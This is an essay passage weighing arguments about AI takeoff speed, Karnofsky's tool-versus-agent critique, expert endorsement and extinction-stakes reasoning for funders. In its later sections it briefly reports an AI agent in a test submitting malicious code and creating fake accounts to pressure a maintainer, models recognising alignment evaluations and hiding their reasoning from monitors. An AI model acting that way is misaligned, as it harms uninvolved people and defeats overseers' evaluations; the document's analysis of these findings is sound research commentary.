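3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++.

Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a deliberate ban. The last premise is supported by a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a system 10% more intelligent than its maker can make a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and a hundred 10% steps would multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times.

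Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still reject a takeoff within days.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence and attacks the assumptions about growth. These vary more than the word "explosion" suggests:

| Assumed growth in intelligence | Time to grow a thousandfold |
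|---|---|
| 2% a year | Almost 350 years |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Bostrom's model of an explosion | Just under 18 months |

Bostrom's model, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts from a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of the next improvement

If the difficulty of improving an AI equals 1/I, where I is its intelligence, then constant effort by human engineers improves it at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. Bostrom sets the doubling time at 18 months. If the AI also contributes effort proportional to its intelligence, and at first equal to that of the engineers, the rate becomes proportional to I × (1 + I). Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. No physical system could reach infinite intelligence, but the formula shows how much the predicted growth depends on the claim that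 improvements get easier.

Thorstad argues that research problems get harder as a field advances. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bostrom had cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as support, assuming that the effort behind it stayed constant. But economists found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the doubling continued only because companies spent far more on it. Better hardware also doesn't translate directly into intelligence. Transistor counts have grown about 33 million times since 1972, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also applies Allen's complexity brake to AI self-improvement,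 noting that the problems an AI must solve to improve itself might get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving them.

One part that is hard to speed up can also limit the whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a task without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole task gets at most ten times faster.

Chalmers had anticipated the worry about diminishing returns and called it perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who differed modestly from an average person yet helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it concerns a talent for design, which many equally intelligent people lacked. Those objections are convincing, but Chalmers has a better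 fallback argument that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's evidence makes a takeoff with infinite growth hard to believe, but a weaker takeoff remains possible. Moore's law held for decades despite falling research productivity because the industry kept adding researchers. A company that can run one AI researcher can run thousands of copies if it has enough chips. Takeoff then depends on whether this extra labour grows faster than the difficulty of the work, which can only be determined by measurement.

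In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI already wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

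The October finding is the stronger evidence about takeoff because it compares progress over time, while Kavukcuoglu was describing a cause of progress. By recursive self-improvement, Kavukcuoglu meant AI helping to build its successors, which can happen without any acceleration. Both statements may be true, because if each advance is harder than the last, the laboratory may need AI's help just to stay on its old trend. Still, the index does not rule out an explosion. Chalmers points out that growth can look explosive on one scale of intelligence and steady on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the meaning of a straight line depends on the units.

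Other evidence fits Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. A large gain in one generation need not shorten the wait for the next, and each new system may take more resources to check than the last.

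Still, progress doesn't have to be explosive to outrun people's ability to respond. In April 2026 a model first broke through a small, weakly defended computer network that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses for tests. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that by December two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models worked without human help, though the institute had turned their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access. Eight months is much longer than the hours or days of Bostrom's fast takeoff, but shorter than most grants.

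### An agent with goals

In 2012, Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if the only doubts had been about when AGI would arrive, how powerful it would be and whether it would really attack people. He had three other objections, the best known being that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent.

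Karnofsky defined an agent as software that calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, and a tool as software that makes the same calculation and then explains the result to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver is free to ignore it. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software, including Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that a tool should therefore be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

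The tool differed from the "oracle" that the institute had discussed, which was a confined AI that answered questions but had aims of its own. A tool would have no aims and so no motive to deceive. People could inspect its reasoning, test ideas safely and ask it how to build a safe agent. Its answers might make all the earlier theory of Friendly AI redundant.

Karnofsky expected three replies. One was that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would turn it into an agent. He answered that programmers could stop the process after a fixed number of rounds and use the result as a new tool. Another was that a tool would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect and let people decide. The third was that somebody might build an agent to gain power over rivals. He accepted that this could happen, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would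 slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, and he thought security measures would be a better defence.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a program. A tool would need to understand what the user wanted, predict the consequences of actions, search an immense range of plans and explain the plan it chose, and each of these steps could go wrong. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. A tool that proposed a DNA sequence to cure cancer might leave doctors with no way to check it. If the designers rewarded explanations that people found convincing, the system would become good at convincing people. Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Cars correct skids and trading programs make trades without human approval, because human advice is often too slow or too expensive.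 He concluded that a safe tool would need much the same experts as a safe agent.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, made the argument about incentives more bluntly than Yudkowsky had. He argued that agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams are careful enough to build tools instead, the seventh may build an agent.

Developments since then support Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on what people would build. The chatbots of the early 2020s resembled Karnofsky's tools, since they produced text and left people to act on it. Developers then connected the same kind of model to browsers, email and payment systems. In December 2026, OpenAI gave subscribers paying $20 a month access to Dots, personal agents that can send email and make purchases on their own initiative, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Karnofsky was right that one system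 can serve as either a tool or an agent, but having the tool option doesn't protect people once users prefer the agent.

He was also too hopeful about transparency. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they are getting better at controlling the content of the reasoning they do show when asked to.

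Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the institute also expected a machine that maximised a definite mathematical goal, whereas today's agents are trained models that follow instructions, with dispositions that their developers shape imperfectly. These agents can still use harmful means. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and no harm resulted. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The model attacked just as often, although it often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less.

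AI agents now exist, and at least one has attacked a stranger's project in pursuit of an assigned task. This is some evidence for the mechanism behind instrumental convergence. It doesn't establish the stronger claim, which Thorstad criticises, that agents with almost any goal would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

Karnofsky's next objection was that even a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built one and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute then switched it on. Even with decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a system secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". The argument for a Friendly AI's safety could fail in the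 same ways. Its designers might also choose values with consequences they had not foreseen, or give it a faulty picture of the world that caused trouble only after the AI had changed its surroundings. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this plan could not be tested first.

Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could be 90% sure today that 100 experts would all miss something tomorrow, since human values are complicated but only finitely so. He had never claimed that a proof would guarantee safety. He thought a proof that an AI's goals would survive its own modifications might give the project a chance, and that the project was doomed without one. Muehlhauser added that if tools were no safer than agents, the objection supported the institute, because the alternative to a difficult attempt at a Friendly AI would be an unfriendly one.

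Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky had not justified the 90% figure. But Karnofsky's worry about feedback is sound and has shaped practice. Developers now release a series of models and study each one's failures, as with Mythos 5. They can do this because takeoff has been gradual enough to leave time between models, so Karnofsky's objection also depends partly on takeoff speed.

### Theory written in advance

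Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's work might prove irrelevant. He thought its scenario was much more specific than it looked, because it required a sudden jump to AGI from a world otherwise like that of 2012. He considered it more likely that specialised AI would first change the world so much that earlier theory no longer applied. He also thought friendliness might turn out to be part of what programmers meant by intelligence, as when the makers of a voice assistant judge it by how helpful it is. He saw a chance of over 90% that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use, or even before anyone had built a computer.

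Karnofsky had pressed the point a year earlier in the conversation with Tallinn that GiveWell published. Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Tallinn admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools without knowing how long it would be before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was "exactly my issue".

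Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood what the donations were for. The institute wanted to train experts who could judge which research would matter as AI changed, and such people would be useful whatever form AGI took. He also argued, without assuming a sudden jump, that machines will eventually perform most tasks but will not necessarily do what people want, and that some of the work that could improve the odds takes so long that it should start early. This argument is easier to believe, but it supports the institute less directly. It gives donors a reason to fund such work, but not necessarily at this institute, since many other groups could claim to be training flexible experts.

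Chalmers offered another defense of early work, arguing that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Their work might achieve nothing, but nobody can judge that without doing a good deal of the thinking first. This is a persuasive reason to support a small field, but a much weaker one for adding researchers beyond the first hundred or funding one theory for a decade.

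The history of AI since 2012 supports much of Karnofsky's doubt. The institute had hoped to specify an AI's goals and prove that they would survive a million changes to its code. Developers instead trained their models on data, and nobody can point to a line of code that contains a model's goal. Thorstad similarly writes that safety techniques for the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to today's deep learning. Even now, researchers with access to the most advanced models avoid looking far ahead. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that can prove useful within 18 months.

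The institute's broad warnings have held up better than its mathematical programme. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues predicted that good behaviour in tests might prove little, because an unsafe AI could pretend. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in a British government test in 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suspecting a test is far from pretending to be good, but it makes the test less informative for the reason they gave. A funder in 2010 could have recognised that a question about how an AI might mislead its makers applies to more designs than a theorem, which applies only to designs that satisfy its assumptions.

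### The case for AI as a normal technology

The strongest current dissent is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but only over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it are separate processes, and the last depends on how fast organisations, habits and laws can change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

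They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. In their view, a catastrophe requires someone to give an AI great power without effective controls. Businesses have reasons not to do that, and a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They would therefore put less effort into perfecting a model's values and more into ordinary defences around it, such as limits on access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. Because so much is uncertain, they recommend policies that help society withstand many kinds of failure, along with research to reduce the uncertainty.

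Their account explains the gap between a 180% rise in coding and a 30% rise in releases better than the theory of a fast takeoff does. It is weaker where harm does not depend on slow institutions adopting AI. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but an attacker can use a new model to break into the hospital's network on the day it comes out. The idea that failures will show up first in small tasks also becomes less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI has already given agents the power to spend a customer's money, which suggests that companies will hand over some kinds of power quickly when customers want it.

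A donor who accepts this dissent could still fund the work Narayanan and Kapoor want, which is gathering evidence about how AI fails and building defences that work even if a model's values are wrong. Those projects have some value in almost any future, whereas a theory of self-modifying agents is valuable mainly if such agents are built.

### Unproven, unlikely and untestable

A critic who calls a premise speculative may mean any of three things, and a sensible funder would respond differently to each. The premise may be *unproven*, meaning that evidence could settle the matter but has not yet. It may be *unlikely*, meaning that the existing evidence counts against it. Or it may be *untestable*, meaning that nothing anyone could observe beforehand would distinguish it from competing premises.

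In an example with invented numbers, a research programme costs $1 million and does $3 million worth of good if takeoff is fast, but none if it is slow. A donor who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance expects $600,000 of benefit and should decline. If a $50,000 study could reveal which kind of takeoff is coming, the donor could fund the programme only if it would help. A 20% chance of a $2 million net gain is worth $400,000, eight times the price of the study. If the chance of a fast takeoff is only 2%, the study is worth $40,000 and the donor should decline that too. If no study could distinguish the two kinds of takeoff, a study would be worth nothing at any probability.

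The claim that AI research will speed itself up is now the clearest example of an unproven premise. *What Improves, Who Drives It* proposes measuring how much each generation improves, how long it takes and what resources it uses, and testing whether improvements in one field carry over to others. If each generation took less time than the last with the same resources, the case for a fast takeoff would be much stronger. These measurements take few resources compared with what is at stake in the decisions that depend on them, and Google DeepMind's report shows that a laboratory can make them.

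Bostrom's premise of a takeoff within hours or days is unlikely, given what Thorstad shows about growth. A funder should give it little weight and prefer work that would also help in a slower transition. Some of the institute's supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected that argument, and Muehlhauser said that the institute did not rely on it.

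The hardest premise to test is that an AI would behave well until it was too powerful to stop, since a safe AI and a deceptive one would pass the same behavioural tests. A funder can ask applicants to propose a test that part of such a claim could fail. For instance, researchers could train a small model to hide a goal and see whether their inspection method finds it. Missing the goal would already be evidence against the method, although a method that finds it might still not work on a much more capable system. Applicants who can't offer even a partial test are asking the funder to rely on their judgement.

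## Should a funder wait until experts endorse the idea?

A funder who must rely on applicants' judgement can look for outside signs that it is good. Holden Karnofsky looked for endorsements of the Singularity Institute's ideas from people who understood AI, and for its staff to succeed at something difficult that outsiders could recognise. He first heard of the institute in 2007 and relied on endorsements until about 2015, when he decided that he had misread the lack of them. He wrote down his reasons at each stage, so other funders can check where the test went wrong.

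### What GiveWell asked for in 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. Because the institute had no immediate plans for more money, Karnofsky asked whether its existing donors should "hold" (keep giving) or "sell" (stop). He still suspected that the institute's work would not help, but he knew little about AI, so he gave that suspicion little weight and looked instead at the views of people who should know more. Most of the famous ones ignored the institute's arguments, and most of those he knew personally shared his doubts. Few of the many impressive people who spoke at the Singularity Summit explicitly endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out.

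Karnofsky also saw few impressive achievements at the institute, by which he meant things that many people had tried and few had managed. Patents, commercially viable inventions and relevant publications would have counted. The institute had some publications, but they were in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned. He didn't think making AI safe required a patent, but he reasoned that people with rare insight should be able to turn it into something others would recognise, and that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

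The staff named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as endorsers. Tallinn, they said, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one. The staff were trying to publish in academic journals. They had little to show partly because they kept changing direction. The programming language Flare, for example, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided that it solved the wrong problem. They also hoped to assemble a panel of recognised experts to sort out the research on subjects such as nutrition, to show their skill at weighing evidence.

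They were less willing to pursue patents and products. They wanted a friendly AI to exist before an unfriendly one, and publishing knowledge that helped anyone build AGI could work against that. Karnofsky thought they could avoid the danger by inventing something harmless, such as better speech recognition or translation.

His example no longer holds up. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation, so an advance in a harmless-looking field did speed up general AI. Still, secrecy can't count in an applicant's favour, because a group with no insights could offer the same excuse. In the LessWrong discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* (2011), one reader cited the secrecy as a reason for not donating, since it left outsiders with no idea what a donation achieved. Another asked how anyone could tell whether the nutrition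 panel had done its job well, arguing that good reasoning is easy to recognise only where the right answer soon becomes obvious. A confidential review by a few AI researchers would have answered the worry about publication, but neither side proposed one in the interview.

### The patient and the bomb

Karnofsky decided that the best next step was to talk to Tallinn. They spoke by phone on 10 May, with Dario Amodei also on the call, and continued by email until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, so his outlook was like that of someone with a terminal disease, who is trying to survive and has little interest in improving ordinary life. To him, asking the institute for by-products it could sell was like requiring that the cure also be useful for something else.

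The comparison explains why Tallinn wanted somebody to search for a cure, but not which researchers to fund. A dying patient has more reason than anyone to check whether a doctor is competent. Tallinn offered some evidence of the staff's competence when he vouched, after programming computers for most of his life, that they were very intelligent and immersed in the problem. But he admitted that he knew little about their research, and he thought their most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

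Karnofsky and Amodei doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to work on it. When Tallinn compared the task to defusing a bomb, Karnofsky asked him to imagine that nobody present knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. Karnofsky argued that people who understand so little cannot help the squad by suggesting ideas and should work on other problems. Amodei added that the bomb might not exist, or might be so different from what they expected that the steps they thought would defuse it were the most likely to set it off.

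In the emails, Karnofsky said he would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the arguments themselves or if he saw a "broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I". Tallinn had already given him a reason to doubt the consensus test. He reported twice that the AI developers he talked to were often unaware of the safety problem, and that those who knew of it had often learned of it through the institute. Because Tallinn was a donor, Karnofsky had reason to discount this impression, but he could have checked it by asking a dozen developers whether they had heard the argument and what they thought of it.

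### The organisational tests of 2012

Half of Karnofsky's May 2012 critique, which is best known for its argument about tool AI, dealt with the institute as an organisation. His first complaint was that its arguments were weak. He had read a very large share of its publications and found no clear answer to his main objections. Because the institute's goals included making people aware of the danger, he took this as a sign that it was bad at its job.

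The institute's supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil as endorsers, but Karnofsky could not find a public statement in which either agreed with its specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Either might have backed the institute because he liked the Summit. A famous person's donation is therefore weak evidence for an idea unless the donor has explained what the money is for.

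Karnofsky found that the institute had few feedback loops, meaning regular real-world tests of whether its work was succeeding. It had begun to publish a strategic plan and monthly updates, but its goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Its staff and supporters often implied that they were more rational than other people. Karnofsky enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality but did not see them as proof of rationality, just as enjoyable essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play. He worried that a group that thought itself more rational would blame its critics' reasoning when it failed to convince them.

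The staff spent much of their time on forum posts, rationality training and popular books, which seemed to him to have little to do with a theory of safe AI. The 2009 theft equalled 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. He wrote that a loss of that size in so small an organisation pointed to a major failure in hiring or financial controls.

Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with most of the complaints about the institute's past competence. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he recalled phoning the institute's advisers when he became executive director. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He had found fixes for many of the institute's problems, such as a donor database and proper bookkeeping, in *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

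The discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) gives the institute's account of the theft. The board reported the crime even though it had expected donors to punish the institute for doing so. It felt that it owed donors honesty, and someone at the institute had read that people who embezzle from charities typically steal from many before one prosecutes. Muehlhauser was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the accounts. A funder who marks a charity down just for admitting a theft gives other charities a reason to hide theirs. It is fairer to ask what controls the charity has added since.

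Another reader asked how donors could know that they weren't just paying for "movement-building leading to no real progress". Muehlhauser argued that the institute had needed to attract money and talented people before it could form a research team. Karnofsky replied that a group with a broader mission should have to meet a higher standard. A group with a narrow task can name its competitors and promise specific results, and donors can hold it to those results. If a group offers to reduce the danger by whatever means seem best, donors can check little except the quality of its people, so they need to be very confident in those people.

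These organisational tests had an advantage over endorsements, because a funder with no knowledge of AI could apply them and the institute could pass them by improving. But they measured how well a team was run, and poor bookkeeping has no bearing on whether the danger the team describes is real.

### How the silence lost its meaning

In 2016 Karnofsky explained his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which had grown out of GiveWell under his leadership. He had assumed that the more important a topic is, the more likely some community of experts studies it. If those experts did not endorse the institute, he thought the simplest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments and could not be bothered to state them. His argument about tools and agents was partly an attempt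 to work out those counterarguments.

He began to doubt the assumption after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. When Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk that January, he said he would probably fund something in the general area, though he still thought AGI "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". The same month, his staff began a short investigation that included interviews with AI researchers. He wanted to know whether so few people worked on the problem because they were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing yet, or despite a reasonable chance that action would help. By June he favoured the second explanation.

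Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, inadvertently tested how AI researchers would respond to arguments about AI risk. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance, thought its message very similar to the institute's, and expected researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received a great deal of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unpersuasive, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could hardly have had a rebuttal already.

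Karnofsky then paused the investigation to wait for the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and the reports he received from it settled the matter for him. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes a delegate who arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk and found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there was work to do. The presidents of two international AI associations attended. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because MIRI had an interest in the outcome and people who dismiss a subject seldom travel to conferences about it. Karnofsky noted that the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But he had expected experts to raise strong counterarguments when they finally discussed the subject, and they did not raise any.

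He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The problem mixed technical and social questions, didn't match any recognisable near-term problem and didn't belong to any particular branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI. He was also influenced by deep learning, which made it look harder to build a tool whose reasoning people could inspect, and by improvements in how MIRI was run.

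Karnofsky's candid account shows that he never funded the idea against expert opinion. By the time he stopped using endorsements as a test, a leading researcher had endorsed the central claim and others were taking it seriously. Some of the evidence was also old. In his 2012 reply, Muehlhauser had pointed out that the latest edition of Russell's textbook, the leading one, included several pages on the risk and discussed the work of researchers linked to the institute.

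Karnofsky saw a drawback to waiting. After Elon Musk's $10 million gift, Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced everyone else, so that the cause had stopped being neglected "just as I saw the case for it". A funder who requires expert endorsement will tend to arrive when other funders do, but money is most useful before then.

### When silence is evidence

A funder can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence, to work out how much a lack of endorsements should matter. In an invented example, a donor gives an odd idea a 20% chance of being sound. If experts have examined the idea, there is an 80% chance that they will endorse it if it is sound and a 5% chance if it is flawed. If they have not examined it, they will not endorse it. If the chance that they have examined it is *e*, the probability of no endorsement is 1 −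 0.8*e* for a sound idea and 1 − 0.05*e* for a flawed one.

| Chance that experts have examined the idea | Chance that it is sound, if nobody endorses it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 5% | 19% |

Expert silence cuts the donor's estimate by about two-thirds in the first row but hardly changes it in the last. Silence is also weaker evidence if experts are afraid of looking foolish. If that fear keeps three-quarters of would-be endorsers quiet, the estimate in the first row rises from 7% to 17%.

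No row in the table exceeds the original 20%. When Karnofsky learned that experts had not engaged with the idea, he had one less reason to reject it, but this was not evidence that the idea was right. He still had to judge the arguments himself or find out what experts thought once they had heard them.

Yudkowsky told a story in the 2014 conversation that illustrates the difference, although his own point was about how governments handle strange emergencies. When the physicist Leo Szilard explained to Albert Einstein how a nuclear chain reaction could work, Einstein answered that he had never thought of it. His earlier silence about atomic bombs was therefore no evidence against them, but his reaction to the explanation was strong evidence, because he understood physics and went on to sign a letter of warning to President Roosevelt. Physicists' silence about a perpetual-motion machine, by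 contrast, should count fully against it, because they know that the conservation of energy rules out every machine of that kind and can ignore the design without reading it.

A funder can often find out in a week of phone calls whether experts have rejected an idea or just haven't examined it. If a researcher rejects the idea for a reason that applies to it, that is evidence against it, even if the reason takes one sentence. If ten researchers each give no reason, or each raise a different objection that the applicant has already answered, the field probably hasn't examined the idea. By this standard, Karnofsky's 2014 test was a good one, and he could have run it in 2011.

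### Keeping out the eccentrics

Most neglected ideas are neglected because they are wrong, so a funder who stops asking for endorsements needs some other filter. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had become more interested in simple, logical arguments that have surprising implications and make many people uncomfortable. He now thought them worth serious attention until somebody found a flaw. In a longer document, he promised to spend more time investigating such ideas and to demand less proof that experts had merely failed to engage with them. He still would not bet on anything he had not investigated thoroughly.

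He had reached this position partly by changing his mind about feedback loops. In 2007 he believed that one person's reasoning is extremely unreliable, and that good ideas come from repeated trial and adjustment or from competition among many people trying different things. Reading history made him less strict about this. Many of the 100 claimed philanthropic successes his staff examined seemed to have involved little feedback and to have turned out close to the founders' original vision. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the American defence research agency DARPA had produced great value with very little competition or accountability. Jeremy Bentham used simple logic to argue for equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts when most people found such views repugnant.

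This evidence supports only a modest conclusion. Engineers at Bell Labs were sheltered from the market, but they could find out within a day whether a transistor amplified a signal. Svante Arrhenius, whom Karnofsky also mentions, is a closer parallel, since he worked out in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the planet, long before anyone could observe the result. But he started from physical measurements. The examples are also subject to selection bias, because historians are more likely to remember the thinkers who were right. Karnofsky thought this bias could not explain everything, because many of the successes came from a handful of very large foundations and many of the scientists had been right repeatedly. His argument gives a funder some hope for work without feedback, but no estimate of how often such work succeeds. He still preferred projects with feedback and believed that most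 useful contributions had depended on it.

That missing success rate matters a great deal. In another invented example, a funder investigates 1,000 neglected ideas, of which 10 are sound, and approves 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones. The funder therefore approves 9 sound ideas and 99 unsound ones, so only 8% of the approved ideas are sound. A second investigation of the same quality would leave about 8 sound ideas and 10 unsound ones, raising the sound share to 45%.

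The second investigation helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Another of Karnofsky's new rules makes that harder: he gives more weight to arguments that attract attention within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, because it noticed the danger from AI early. He added that too few of its members gave enough weight to feedback loops. Members read the same essays and talk to each other, so many may agree without having judged an argument independently. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and then joined Open Philanthropy. He acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part in changing his views, though he thought it a minor one. Before making a large grant, a funder in his position could pay someone outside the movement, preferably a specialist who expects the idea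 to fail, to spend a month looking for flaws.

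## Does a tiny chance of preventing extinction justify a grant?

Suppose the specialist reports after a month that the idea isn't absurd, but that the project has perhaps one chance in a billion of preventing a catastrophe. Most funders would turn it down. Some of the Singularity Institute's early supporters would have told them to fund it anyway, because a billionth of a large enough benefit is still large.

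### The argument from stakes

Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how large that number might be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. Every century of delay in settling it would then mean losing about that many possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If the inhabitants were minds simulated on computers, the loss would be nearer 10²⁹ lives a second.

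Bostrom argued that this is a reason for caution rather than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down their settlement by decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that humanity never settles them is worth a delay of at least that long. The Singularity Institute was shifting its focus from speed to safety at about the same time.

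The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered a *person-affecting* view, on which extinction is bad only for people alive at the time or earlier. On this view, some six billion people would each lose about 40 years of life. He thought this very important, but similar in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so a donor would have to compare particular opportunities. Bostrom added that if people now alive have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy a settled universe, the stakes may be astronomical for them too. But they might die of old age while waiting, so on this view speed matters as well as safety.

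A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made the argument counting only lives on Earth. If a billion people live there at any time for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

These numbers make it very easy for a grant to look worthwhile. At GiveWell's figure of about $4,100 per death averted, $500,000 spent on bed nets averts about 122 deaths. A research grant of the same size could match that with a very small chance of preventing extinction:

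| Lives at stake | Chance of success that matches the nets |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive today | 1 in 66 million |
| 10¹⁶ future people on Earth | 1 in 82 trillion |
| 10²³ people in the Virgo Supercluster | 1 in 820 quintillion |

Nobody can distinguish a 1 in 82 trillion chance from one a thousand times smaller, so a funder who accepts the second or third row has no practical way to reject any proposal that mentions extinction, including two proposals that contradict each other.

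### Eight lives per dollar

In the closing talk of the 2009 Singularity Summit, Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, based her estimate on only the roughly seven billion people then alive, leaving out future generations. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she put the risk from AI at 7%, which the blogger took to mean the chance that the world would end. She concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the subject and fund AI research and the institute. The blogger found the calculation silly.

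People argued about Salamon's result for years. In the comments under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), one reader transcribed her words: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." The reader added that a slide had shown the same figure. Another commenter wrote that a rough calculation that gave such an answer was probably wrong. A third promised to give to the institute if the claim was true.

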